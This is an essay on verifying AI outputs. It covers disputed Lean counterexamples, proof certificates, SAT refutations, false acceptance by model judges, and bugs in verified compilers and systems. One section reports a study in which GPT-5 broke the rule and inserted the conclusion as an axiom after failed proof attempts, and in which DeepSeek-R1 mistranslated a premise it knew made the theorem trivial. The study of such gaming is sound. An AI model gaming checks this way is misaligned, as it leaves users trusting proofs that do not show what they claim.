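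On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced such groups in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains the construction, which also turns on carrying. Each group combines a commutative group $D$ with a second group $H$ that acts on it, and its algebra satisfies

$$L(D \rtimes H) \cong L^\infty(\widehat{D}) \rtimes H$$

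Here $\widehat{D}$ is a probability space derived from $D$. The right-hand side depends on this space and on how $H$ moves its points, but not on the rule for addition in $D$. OpenAI's construction keeps $H$ and changes that rule. In one version of $D$, adding any element to itself gives zero, while in the other, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together. The resulting groups are therefore different, although their algebras are the same.

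The model that found the argument also wrote the Lean version. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's repository listed no uses of `sorry` in any of the ten formal proofs.

Nielsen objected that the disproof was invalid. On 13 September theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a mathematicians' social network, quoted the abstract of Nielsen's paper. According to the abstract, Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen formalized both in Lean, also without `sorry`, and concluded that the conjecture was still open.

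Each side therefore had Lean code that compiled. If Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel worked correctly, Lean can't have accepted proofs of both a theorem and its negation from the same axioms. Unless one side added an axiom, at least one of the two formal statements must mean something other than what its author says it means. Someone has to compare both sets of definitions with the standard ones to find out which, because compiling the files again wouldn't show it.

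Other work contradicts Nielsen's conclusion that the conjecture remains open. Zhou had drafted a different counterexample by 27 July, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It keeps $D$ and $H$ and changes only how $H$ acts on $D$. Lean checked selected parts of the argument, and Zhou takes responsibility for the whole. Zhou also treats OpenAI's construction as a valid counterexample. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, builds a third counterexample from 4 × 4 matrices of whole numbers. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI.

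Zhou's and OpenAI's counterexamples both depend on the formula above, so they are not fully independent, but the formula is a standard result. The conjecture is false even if one sets OpenAI's code aside. These works test the conjecture, not Nielsen's reading of the Lean files, which remains one author's claim. The mathematicians who criticized OpenAI's ten results in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* complained about missing credit in two of the other results.

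### Do models mistranslate to make a proof easier?

A model that writes both the statement and the proof could make its task easier by changing the statement. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this on 303 logic problems in English. The model had to translate each problem's premises into Lean axioms and its conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem, prove its negation, or report that it could do neither. These problems leave more room for mistranslation than ordinary mathematics does, because the model has no library of definitions to draw on and writes all the axioms itself.

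In the main experiments, the model translated each problem and wrote the proof in one pass. When it was free to choose its answer, 94–98% of its "true" and "false" answers were correct. The researchers then ran each problem twice, telling the model to prove "true" in one run and "false" in the other. Unless the premises contradict each other, a faithful translation can't support both answers, so proofs of both suggest a mistranslation. In some runs, the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

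Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming, which they define as mistranslation that lets a proof succeed where a faithful version would have failed. When given the wrong answer to prove, the models usually reported failure. On the larger of the two problem sets, each model proved both answers for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems, and for at most four after the researchers excluded faulty problems. The hint may have had some effect. A language model acting as judge attributed 35% of the wrong answers to mistranslation with the hint and 16% without it, but these percentages come from only 17 and 12 cases.

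The results were worse when the researchers split the work, so that one call to the model wrote the translation and a second had to prove the theorem without changing that translation. Only 70–91% of the "true" and "false" answers were correct. GPT-5 broke the rule and added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, GPT-5 had added the conclusion as an axiom. The model tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but its translations were sometimes wrong to begin with.

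In one problem, a premise gave the place where someone had won and the conclusion named the event, but the premises lacked a rule connecting the two. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already named the event, although it had written in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to derive the conclusion and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain".

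A program can detect an added axiom by comparing the two files. Mistranslated premises are harder to catch because the files agree. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also missed an error in a one-pass run, where DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The study may therefore have undercounted mistranslations. Both models it tested date from 2025.

### Translations that repair a faulty proof

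If the aim is to establish a theorem, only the formal statement has to be faithful, and any valid proof will do. But someone who wants to use Lean to check whether a written proof is correct also needs a faithful translation of that proof.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) deliberately put errors into proofs to test whether autoformalization (translation into a formal language by a model) preserves them. In one example, the original proof derives 2*x* = 14 from 2*x* + 3 = 17 and concludes that *x* = 7. They changed the 14 to 16. A faithful translation contains 2*x* = 16, and Lean rejects the step. If the model silently restores the 14, Lean accepts the translation, and the reader wrongly concludes that the written proof was sound.

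The researchers made 2,637 such edits to problems from two collections, with 744 problems in all. They changed a number, replaced a symbol with its opposite, or deleted the justification for a step. For comparison, some of the edits changed the theorem statements. All seven models they tested had trouble and rarely followed the edits to the proofs. Four were small theorem provers trained to find proofs, so a tendency to repair errors is unsurprising. But the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro and two specialized translation systems were not reliably faithful either.

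The style in which a correct proof was written also affected how often the models translated it correctly. Gui and colleagues tested each problem in its original form and in four paraphrases, 3,720 versions in total. A failed translation is therefore weak evidence against a proof, just as a successful one is weak evidence that the written argument had no errors.

### Ways to check a statement

One cheap check is to try to disprove the formal statement. For the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a short proof is enough:

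```lean
theorem not_fermat : ¬ Fermat :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The symbol `¬` means "not". The proof assumes a proof `h` of `Fermat` and applies it to *x* = *y* = *z* = 0 and *n* = 3. The first use of the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` proves that 3 is at least 3, so `h` implies that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³. The second proves that the two sides are equal, which is a contradiction.

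AI tools can find counterexamples that experts miss. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reproduces Buzzard's account of having two language models write an exposition of some algebra he needed. He read it and noticed nothing wrong, but a tool from Logos found a counterexample to one of the claims. The models had described a standard construction incorrectly. However, a search for counterexamples can't expose a statement that is true but too weak, such as `safe`, the theorem that 1,000 minus the dose is at least zero.

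Tests can help find weak statements and faulty definitions, though they cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. One kind of test is a small theorem. For the dosing program, one could prove that `dose 20` is 300, and the proof would fail if someone had typed 150 in place of 15. For the classification of finite simple groups, one could prove that the library's version of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, has the right number of elements, about 8 × 10⁵³. One can also break the program on purpose. If `dose` always returned 5,000, `safe` would still hold but `dose_le_limit` would not, which shows that only the second theorem limits the dose.

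In back-translation, a model translates the formal statement into English without access to the original, and a person compares the result with what the author meant. This lets specialists who don't know Lean take part. However, a model may describe the two-line statement as Fermat's Last Theorem because it looks so similar, much as the models in Gui and colleagues' tests restored the expected number. Asking the model for the range of every variable and the full definition of every term may help.

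Two people can also formalize a statement separately and try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The attempt would fail if, for example, only one version of Fermat's Last Theorem allowed zero. But once Lean has accepted proofs of both versions, their equivalence is no evidence that they mean the same thing, because any two proved statements imply each other, even Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2. The two people then have to compare their definitions, for example by proving that two definitions of a sporadic group describe the same group. Agreement is also weaker evidence when language models wrote both versions, since different models often make the same mistakes.

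None of these checks replaces a reader who knows the subject. A pharmacist who compared the one-line dosing rule with the label would notice that the rule gives a 55 kg adult 825 mg instead of 1,000 mg. `dose_le_limit` can't reveal this error because it only sets an upper limit. Expert reading is slow, but once experts have approved a definition in a shared library, every theorem that uses it benefits. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis could use a definition that experts had already read, whereas the statement of the classification of finite simple groups still depends on about 5,600 lines that need careful reading.

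## Tasks whose answers can be checked more easily than found

It takes an expert to read 5,600 lines of definitions, but many answers are easy for anyone to check. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by writing out a multiplication:

$$193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287 = 147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927$$

Cole said finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Checking them takes less than an hour with pencil and paper, and the check would work just as well if he had guessed them or a language model had produced them.

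Cook argues in *Automation and Validation* that a system that is right nine times out of ten can be very useful if its users can identify the wrong answers. When the check is exact, the system's error rate affects only how many attempts it takes to get a correct answer. A fallible check also accepts some wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers it accepts is called its false acceptance rate.

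### Certificates

Cole's factors are a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm an answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that programs for complex tasks should produce a certificate with every answer. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program reports that the largest number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18. It is easy to confirm that 18 divides both, but not that nothing larger does. An extended version of Euclid's ancient algorithm also returns the numbers 4 and −5, for which

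$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 + (−5) × 198, which equals 18, so it can't be larger than 18. The user can check this without knowing how the program found 4 and −5, or why such a pair always exists.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the paper, came to this view because of a bug in their software library, LEDA. The library included a test of whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network for which the test had returned "no", along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm had a correct proof, but the code had a mistake that took them days to find. Later versions return evidence for each answer. A "yes" comes with a layout, and a "no" comes with a part of the network that contains one of two small patterns known to be impossible to draw without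 crossings.

Certificates can also show that an answer is the best possible. Suppose a laboratory runs two kinds of test. The first takes 1 hour of machine time and 3 hours of staff time, the second takes 2 hours of each, and the week has 40 machine hours and 60 staff hours. If the laboratory runs $x_1$ tests of the first kind and $x_2$ of the second, the limits are

$$x_1 + 2x_2 \le 40, \qquad 3x_1 + 2x_2 \le 60$$

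A program returns a plan with 10 of the first and 15 of the second, 25 in all, which fits both limits. Adding the two limits gives $4x_1 + 4x_2 \le 100$, and dividing by 4 shows that no plan exceeds 25, so this plan is the best possible. Multiplying each limit by ¼ before adding gives the same bound, and this pair of weights, ¼ and ¼, is the certificate.

The laboratory's problem is a linear program, and the weights are a dual solution. In general, the task is to maximise $c^Tx$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$. For any weights $y \ge 0$ with $y^TA \ge c^T$,

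$$c^Tx \le y^TAx \le y^Tb$$

A plan whose value equals $y^Tb$ is therefore optimal. Such checks catch real errors. When McConnell and colleagues used Mathematica 4.2 to find the smallest *x* that equals both 1 and 2, it returned 2. Most linear-programming software rounds its intermediate results, so an exact check has to redo the last part of the calculation in fractions.

### Proofs that no solution exists

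A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Suppose a waterworks has two pumps, A and B, and four rules:

1. At least one pump runs.
2. If B runs, A runs.
3. If A runs, B runs.
4. The pumps never run together.

Running both pumps satisfies the first three rules, and anyone can confirm it. Adding the fourth rule leaves no solution, so a solver that reports this has no example to show, but it can supply a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) refutes an equivalent set of conditions in two steps. First, if A is off, rule 1 requires B to run, which breaks rule 2, so A must run. Second, since A runs, rule 3 requires B to run too, which breaks rule 4.

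In LRAT, a standard format for these proofs, every step lists, in order, the earlier conditions it uses. The checker follows the list without searching, so it can be small enough to be proved correct. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking an LRAT proof can now be faster than solving the problem.

The solvers need checking. Philipp found that four of them, including Microsoft's widely used z3, sometimes report that a problem has no solution when it has one. A fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it had received, another mismatch between statement and intention. Three proof checkers, including the well-known drat-trim, also had faults. To fix this, Philipp had AI agents write new checkers, along with proofs that the checkers are sound.

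A certificate can also contain known gaps. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), a computer search for certain number grids, uses a proof format with "trusted" steps. The checker accepts these steps without deriving them, so the result depends on the program that supplied them.

### Programs that carry a proof

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), applied the same idea to software from strangers. The computer that will run the program, called the host, publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The exchange then works as follows:

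1. The supplier writes the program and proves that it obeys the policy. This may be slow and may need human help.
2. The supplier sends the program and the proof together.
3. The host works out from the program what the proof has to establish, and runs a small checker on the proof.
4. If the checker accepts, the host runs the program as often as it likes without further safety checks.

The host doesn't need to know who the supplier is. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof usually no longer fits and the host rejects it. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. The filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a common system that interprets each instruction and checks memory access during execution.

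A filter that obeys the memory policy can still pick out the wrong messages. The same method would let a host run code written by an untrusted language model, but it would guarantee only the properties in the policy.

### Four kinds of check

How far a user can rely on an unreliable source depends on the check that the task allows.

| Available check | Examples |
|---|---|
| Exact and cheap | Factors of a number, a timetable without clashes, the best plan in a linear program |
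| Exact but costly | A new theorem, a program that must work for every input |
| Only statistical | Translations, summaries, labels for photographs |
| Only later events | Forecasts, many diagnoses |

A small change can move a task from the first row to the second. One such task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. For *n* = 7,824 such a colouring exists, and storing it at one bit per number takes less than a kilobyte. For *n* = 7,825 there is none, and the proof of this that Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced in 2016 took up about 200 terabytes.

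Everyday programming sits between the second and third rows. A program can be checked exactly if somebody writes a full specification and a proof, but most people run tests instead. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how many wrong solutions to a set of short programming exercises passed the original tests, using a larger set of tests to identify the wrong solutions. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. A stronger model gets the obvious cases right, so its remaining mistakes tend to be in cases the tests don't cover. A false acceptance rate measured on one model may therefore greatly underestimate the rate for its successor.

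Cancer screening falls between the last two rows. A biopsy can settle within days whether a spot on a scan is a tumour, so a hospital can measure how often its scan readers are wrong. It takes years to find out whether a small, slow-growing tumour would have harmed the patient, and if a surgeon removes it, nobody will ever know. A single outcome is also too little to check a probability forecast. A dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, but it should rain on about 70 of every 100 days with that forecast. A forecaster of rare disasters may never have 100 cases to check.

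Many requests combine several kinds of task. In a request for a child's acetaminophen dose, the multiplication can be checked exactly, but deciding whether the child needs the drug takes judgement.

### What a fallible judge adds

For tasks without an exact check, developers often use a second language model to judge the first one's answers. Suppose 95% of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 98% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 9,310 of the 9,500 right ones and 100 of the 500 wrong ones. About 1% of the accepted answers are then wrong, compared with 5% of all the answers.

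The same judge does far worse on a hard problem where only 1% of the answers are right. It accepts 98 of the 100 right answers and 1,980 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 95% of what it accepts is wrong. Bayes' rule covers both cases. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $\tau$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

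To get down to 1% wrong answers on the hard problem, the judge would need a false acceptance rate of about one in 10,000.

A system that keeps generating answers until one passes will often be in this position, because it spends most of its attempts on problems that it can't solve. Let $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$ be the chance that the judge accepts any given attempt. Iyengar shows that after $N$ independent attempts, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

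$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are right, and more attempts don't change it. On the hard problem, at least one of 20 attempts passes 99% of the time, but the accepted answer is right less than 5% of the time.

Retrying can even cancel out the benefit of a judge on an easy set of questions. Suppose a model always gets 95 of 100 questions right and always gets the other five wrong. After one attempt at each, the judge accepts about 93 right answers and one wrong one. If the system retries every question until the judge accepts an answer, and each new wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of being accepted, it ends with 95 right answers and five wrong ones, the same 5% error rate as with no judge. Stroebl, Kapoor and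 Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

Google's mathematics agent Aletheia generates and revises solutions until its own verifier accepts one or it reaches a limit on the number of calls, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. Researchers used this kind of AI screening on 700 conjectures marked as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems, then had human experts examine the candidates. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that 13 of the conjectures were settled, five by solutions that seemed to be new and eight by solutions already in the literature.

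A low success rate matters much less when answers can be checked exactly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and accepted only solutions in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, but no reader had to sort its valid proofs from its faulty ones.

### How often model judges accept wrong answers

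Published false acceptance rates for model judges range from about 2% to over 50%. Iyengar's figures come from the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, gives figures for another language model on the same problems and for AceMath-7B-RM, a small model trained to score mathematical answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on legal questions.

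| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, on average (Iyengar) | 50.7% | 6.9% |
| A language model on MATH-500 (*Checking the Checkers*) | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (*Checking the Checkers*) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Legal judge (*Beyond Case Law*) | 3.2% | 15.0% |

The first two judges are lenient. If 90% of answers were right, the first row's judges would cut the share of errors among accepted answers only from 10% to about 6%. The last two judges are strict, but their tasks were easier because the wrong answers in the AceMath test were artificial and the legal judge could compare each answer with an official one. Small models used as judges also tend to be lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best judges made 60–65% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers.

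Several judges are often little better than one, because a plausible mistake can fool them all. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it raised the acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%, so voting did not help. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a nine-call vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied grading against written criteria. On 84 items that a specialised grading model had confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

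Most of these judges are a year or two old, and so are the models they judged. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, a November 2026 study of AI-written simulators, tested judges based on Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models. Of the answers the Haiku judges accepted, 1.1% to 3.5% were wrong. In one comparison, a Sonnet judge accepted 94% of the answers, and none of those were wrong. When a check designed for the task accepted the same number of answers as the Haiku judges, 0.0% to 0.2% were wrong. These error rates are shares of accepted answers, so by Bayes' rule they would rise if the simulators were worse.

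Ordinary software can judge some answers, but it tends to reject right ones rather than accept wrong ones. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict algebra program with a small language model as judges of 400 answers to mathematics problems. They disagreed on 59 answers, all of which the language model accepted and the program rejected. The program accepted no wrong answers, but it sometimes rejected right ones written in a form it couldn't read. When a leading model replaced the small one, most of the disagreements were over right answers that the program couldn't read.

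### People who review AI answers

Human reviewers also accept wrong answers, particularly when they see the answer before forming their own view. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%. Differences in difficulty between the images may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

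In the same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with management consultants. They chose a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants who worked without GPT-4 solved it, compared with 60–70% of those who had it. Today's models would probably solve that problem, but the experiment measured how people respond to a persuasive mistake, and better models may make more persuasive mistakes.

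An organisation that relies on human review can measure its false acceptance rate by slipping known errors into the queue. If a pharmacist approves four of 20 planted dosing errors, the rate is roughly 20%, the same as for the invented judge above. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, or the figure will be too low. Asking reviewers to write down their own answer first removes the influence of the model's suggestion, but also most of the time saved.

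### Lean as a judge of ordinary answers

A Lean proof is a much stricter test than a model's opinion, so several groups have tried to use Lean to judge answers written in ordinary language. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this on 378 MATH-500 problems:

1. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and software grouped those with the same final answer.
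2. A second small model translated the problem, together with each of the four most common answers, into a Lean statement.
3. Software searched for a proof of each statement.
4. If it found any proofs, the method picked the most common answer that had one.

Only 28% of the problems had at least one proved answer. A failed attempt is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, since the translation may be faulty, the library may lack a lemma, or the search may run out of time. Suppose 90% of answers are right, and the search proves 30% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. After a failed attempt, the chance that the answer is right falls only from 90% to 86%. If the search could prove 80% of the right answers, a failure would lower the chance to 64%.

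Successful proofs were not fully reliable either. The method chose the right answer 96% of the time when the proved answers accounted for at least three quarters of the 32 solutions, but 20% of the time (two of ten problems) when they accounted for less than a quarter. In the latter cases, Lean had typically proved something about a rare answer and failed to settle the popular one.

A wrong answer can get a proof because the proved statement may be a wrong translation of the problem. The researchers estimated that only about 43% of the proved statements matched the problem, based on one person's examination of 45 sampled cases. For a problem whose answer was 129, one proved statement was that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true whatever the problem's answer is.

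Bourigault and colleagues therefore let the method abstain unless enough of the 32 solutions have a usable translation and a proof, and the proved answer is well ahead of any unproved rival. They set these thresholds on problems with known answers, so that with 95% confidence at most 15% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With the original translator and the more cautious of two statistical tests, no threshold qualified in any of 20 random splits of the data, so the method abstained on every problem. A translator trained for theorem proving raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%. A threshold then qualified in 17 of 20 splits, and the method answered about 48% of the problems, with 98% accuracy.

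A simpler method that abstained whenever the 32 solutions disagreed too much, without using Lean, did almost as well. It answered 89% of the problems with 97% accuracy. On problems this easy, agreement among the solutions is already strong evidence, and much of the Lean proofs' apparent value may come from the fact that they were found mostly where the solutions agreed. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets thresholds in a similar way for a language-model judge that searches the web when it is unsure and abstains if that doesn't help. Both guarantees assume that future questions resemble the ones used to set the thresholds.

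### When formal translation raises or lowers accuracy

A model can also translate a question into a formal language and have a solver work out the answer. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with direct answering for five models. The solver was z3, an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logical conditions.

| Model | Problem set | Direct answer | Translation and solver |
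|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | ProofWriter | 40.6% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini | ProofWriter | 88.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | ProofWriter | 94.2% | 49.4% |
| o3-mini | FOLIO | 94.5% | 50.0% |

ProofWriter problems state every fact and rule explicitly, so there is little to misinterpret, and the solver does the deduction that weak models find hard. FOLIO's sentences are closer to ordinary English, and all five models did worse on it with the solver than without. DeepSeek R1 lost almost half its accuracy with the solver even on ProofWriter, so results also depend on how well the model writes for the solver. Losses of this size must come mainly from the translations, because z3's bugs are far too rare to explain them.

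The models date from early 2025, and newer ones probably translate better. Ganguly and colleagues also found a way to flag possible wrong answers without knowing the right ones. They had a model translate the same problem many times and measured how much the structure of the translations varied. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, this variation separated right from wrong answers very well, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the same problems it was little better than chance.

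## Bugs found in formally verified software

The solver z3 is also part of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes down what a function should do next to its code, and Dafny tries to prove that the code does this for every permitted input. This function finds the largest dose in a patient's record:

```dafny
method MaxDose(doses: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
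  requires |doses| > 0
  ensures m in doses
  ensures forall d :: d in doses ==> d <= m
{
  m := doses[0];
  for i := 1 to |doses|
    invariant m in doses
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> doses[j] <= m
  {
    if doses[i] > m { m := doses[i]; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the function runs. Here, the list must contain at least one dose. The two `ensures` lines form the postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes. The result `m` must be one of the doses, and no dose can be larger than `m`. Without the first `ensures` line, a function that added 1 to the largest dose would pass, and without the second, so would one that always returned the first dose.

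The usual notation for such a claim is

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

which here means that if the precondition $P$ holds when the code $C$ starts, $C$ will finish and the postcondition $Q$ will then hold. The difficult part is the loop, because it can run any number of times. The programmer therefore supplies invariants, which are facts that stay true from one pass to the next. Here they are that `m` is in the list and that none of the first `i` doses is larger than `m`. Dafny uses z3 to prove three things:

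1. The invariants hold at the start, when `m` is the first dose and `i` is 1.
2. If they hold before a pass, they also hold after it, when `i` is one larger.
3. At the end, `i` equals the length of the list, so the invariants imply the postcondition.

The proof covers lists of every length except zero. Dafny rejects any verified code that might call the function with an empty list, but it can't stop a program in another language from doing so. The proof also depends on the verifier, compiler and chip working correctly, and on the postcondition being what the clinic needs. Several groups have examined verified programs to find out how often such assumptions fail.

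### An operating-system kernel

An operating system's kernel, which is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel, controls all of a computer's memory and hardware, so an error in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believe was the first complete correctness proof for a general-purpose kernel. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

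They used the proof assistant Isabelle to relate three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what each request to the kernel should do. A more detailed one, generated by software from a prototype, includes the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C program. They proved that the C program refines the detailed description, meaning that it does only what that description allows, and that the detailed description refines the abstract one. The C program therefore does only what the abstract specification allows. It can't crash or go into an endless loop, even if a malicious program is running on top of it, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

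The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. At 220 working days a year, the proof took about half a day of work per line of C.

Student projects and a port of the kernel to another type of processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the code. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were typos or places where a programmer had misread the detailed description. In one, the hardware used 255 to report that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for a null value. Many of the 144 were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The first 16 were found before the main verification work and without a systematic search, so they don't show how many defects thorough testing would have found.

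Klein and colleagues assumed in their proof that the C compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code were correct. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the team has since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

Another way to deal with the compiler is to verify it. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, guarantees that if it successfully compiles a program, and the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, the assembly code behaves as the source code requires (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*).

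*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of tests on CompCert and ten other compilers. The researchers used their tool Csmith to generate random C programs that each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and the researchers could usually identify it by comparing its output with the majority's. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

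Csmith initially found six bugs in CompCert that made it silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not cover. One made the compiled program treat `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although it is always true because the part in brackets is always 0 or 1. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the faulty instructions.

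CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the new version. Csmith had found bugs in the code-optimising stages of every other compiler it tested. These stages accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs it found in GCC, a widely used free compiler. CompCert's optimising stages are verified, and Csmith found no bugs in them. Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the result covers only part of the C language.

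Later CompCert bugs were also outside the proof. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed incorrectly in the assembly code. It also mentions two instructions that overwrote registers (small stores inside the processor), an effect missing from the formal model. Engineers now use CompCert in a control platform for nuclear safety systems. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that they strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions.

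### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several servers, which follow a protocol for exchanging messages to keep the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to program because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs and found 16 in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs.

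| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network | 11 | The server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the 11 bugs in the first row came from a mismatch between what the proof assumed and what the surrounding code did. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a message format that allows losses and duplicates. A duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data, and a single lost message could keep an update from reaching users of another server.

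Together, two of the tool bugs caused IronFleet's verification to pass any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The copy of z3 that came with IronFleet crashed because of incompatible libraries, and the program that ran the verifier did not detect the crash and reported success. IronFleet's developers did not accept the specification bug as a bug, because they understood the promised guarantee differently.

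Fonseca and colleagues attribute the zero in the last row to redundancy. An error survives in a verified component only if the code is wrong and the specification or verifier is also wrong in a way that hides it.

They also went through a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 555 bugs, 12 of them in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more features and users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, argued for comparing verified systems with systems checked by other techniques, to find out which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The study can't answer that question, but it suggests verifying storage and management tools next, since they had 390 of the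 555 bugs.

### The lean-zip test

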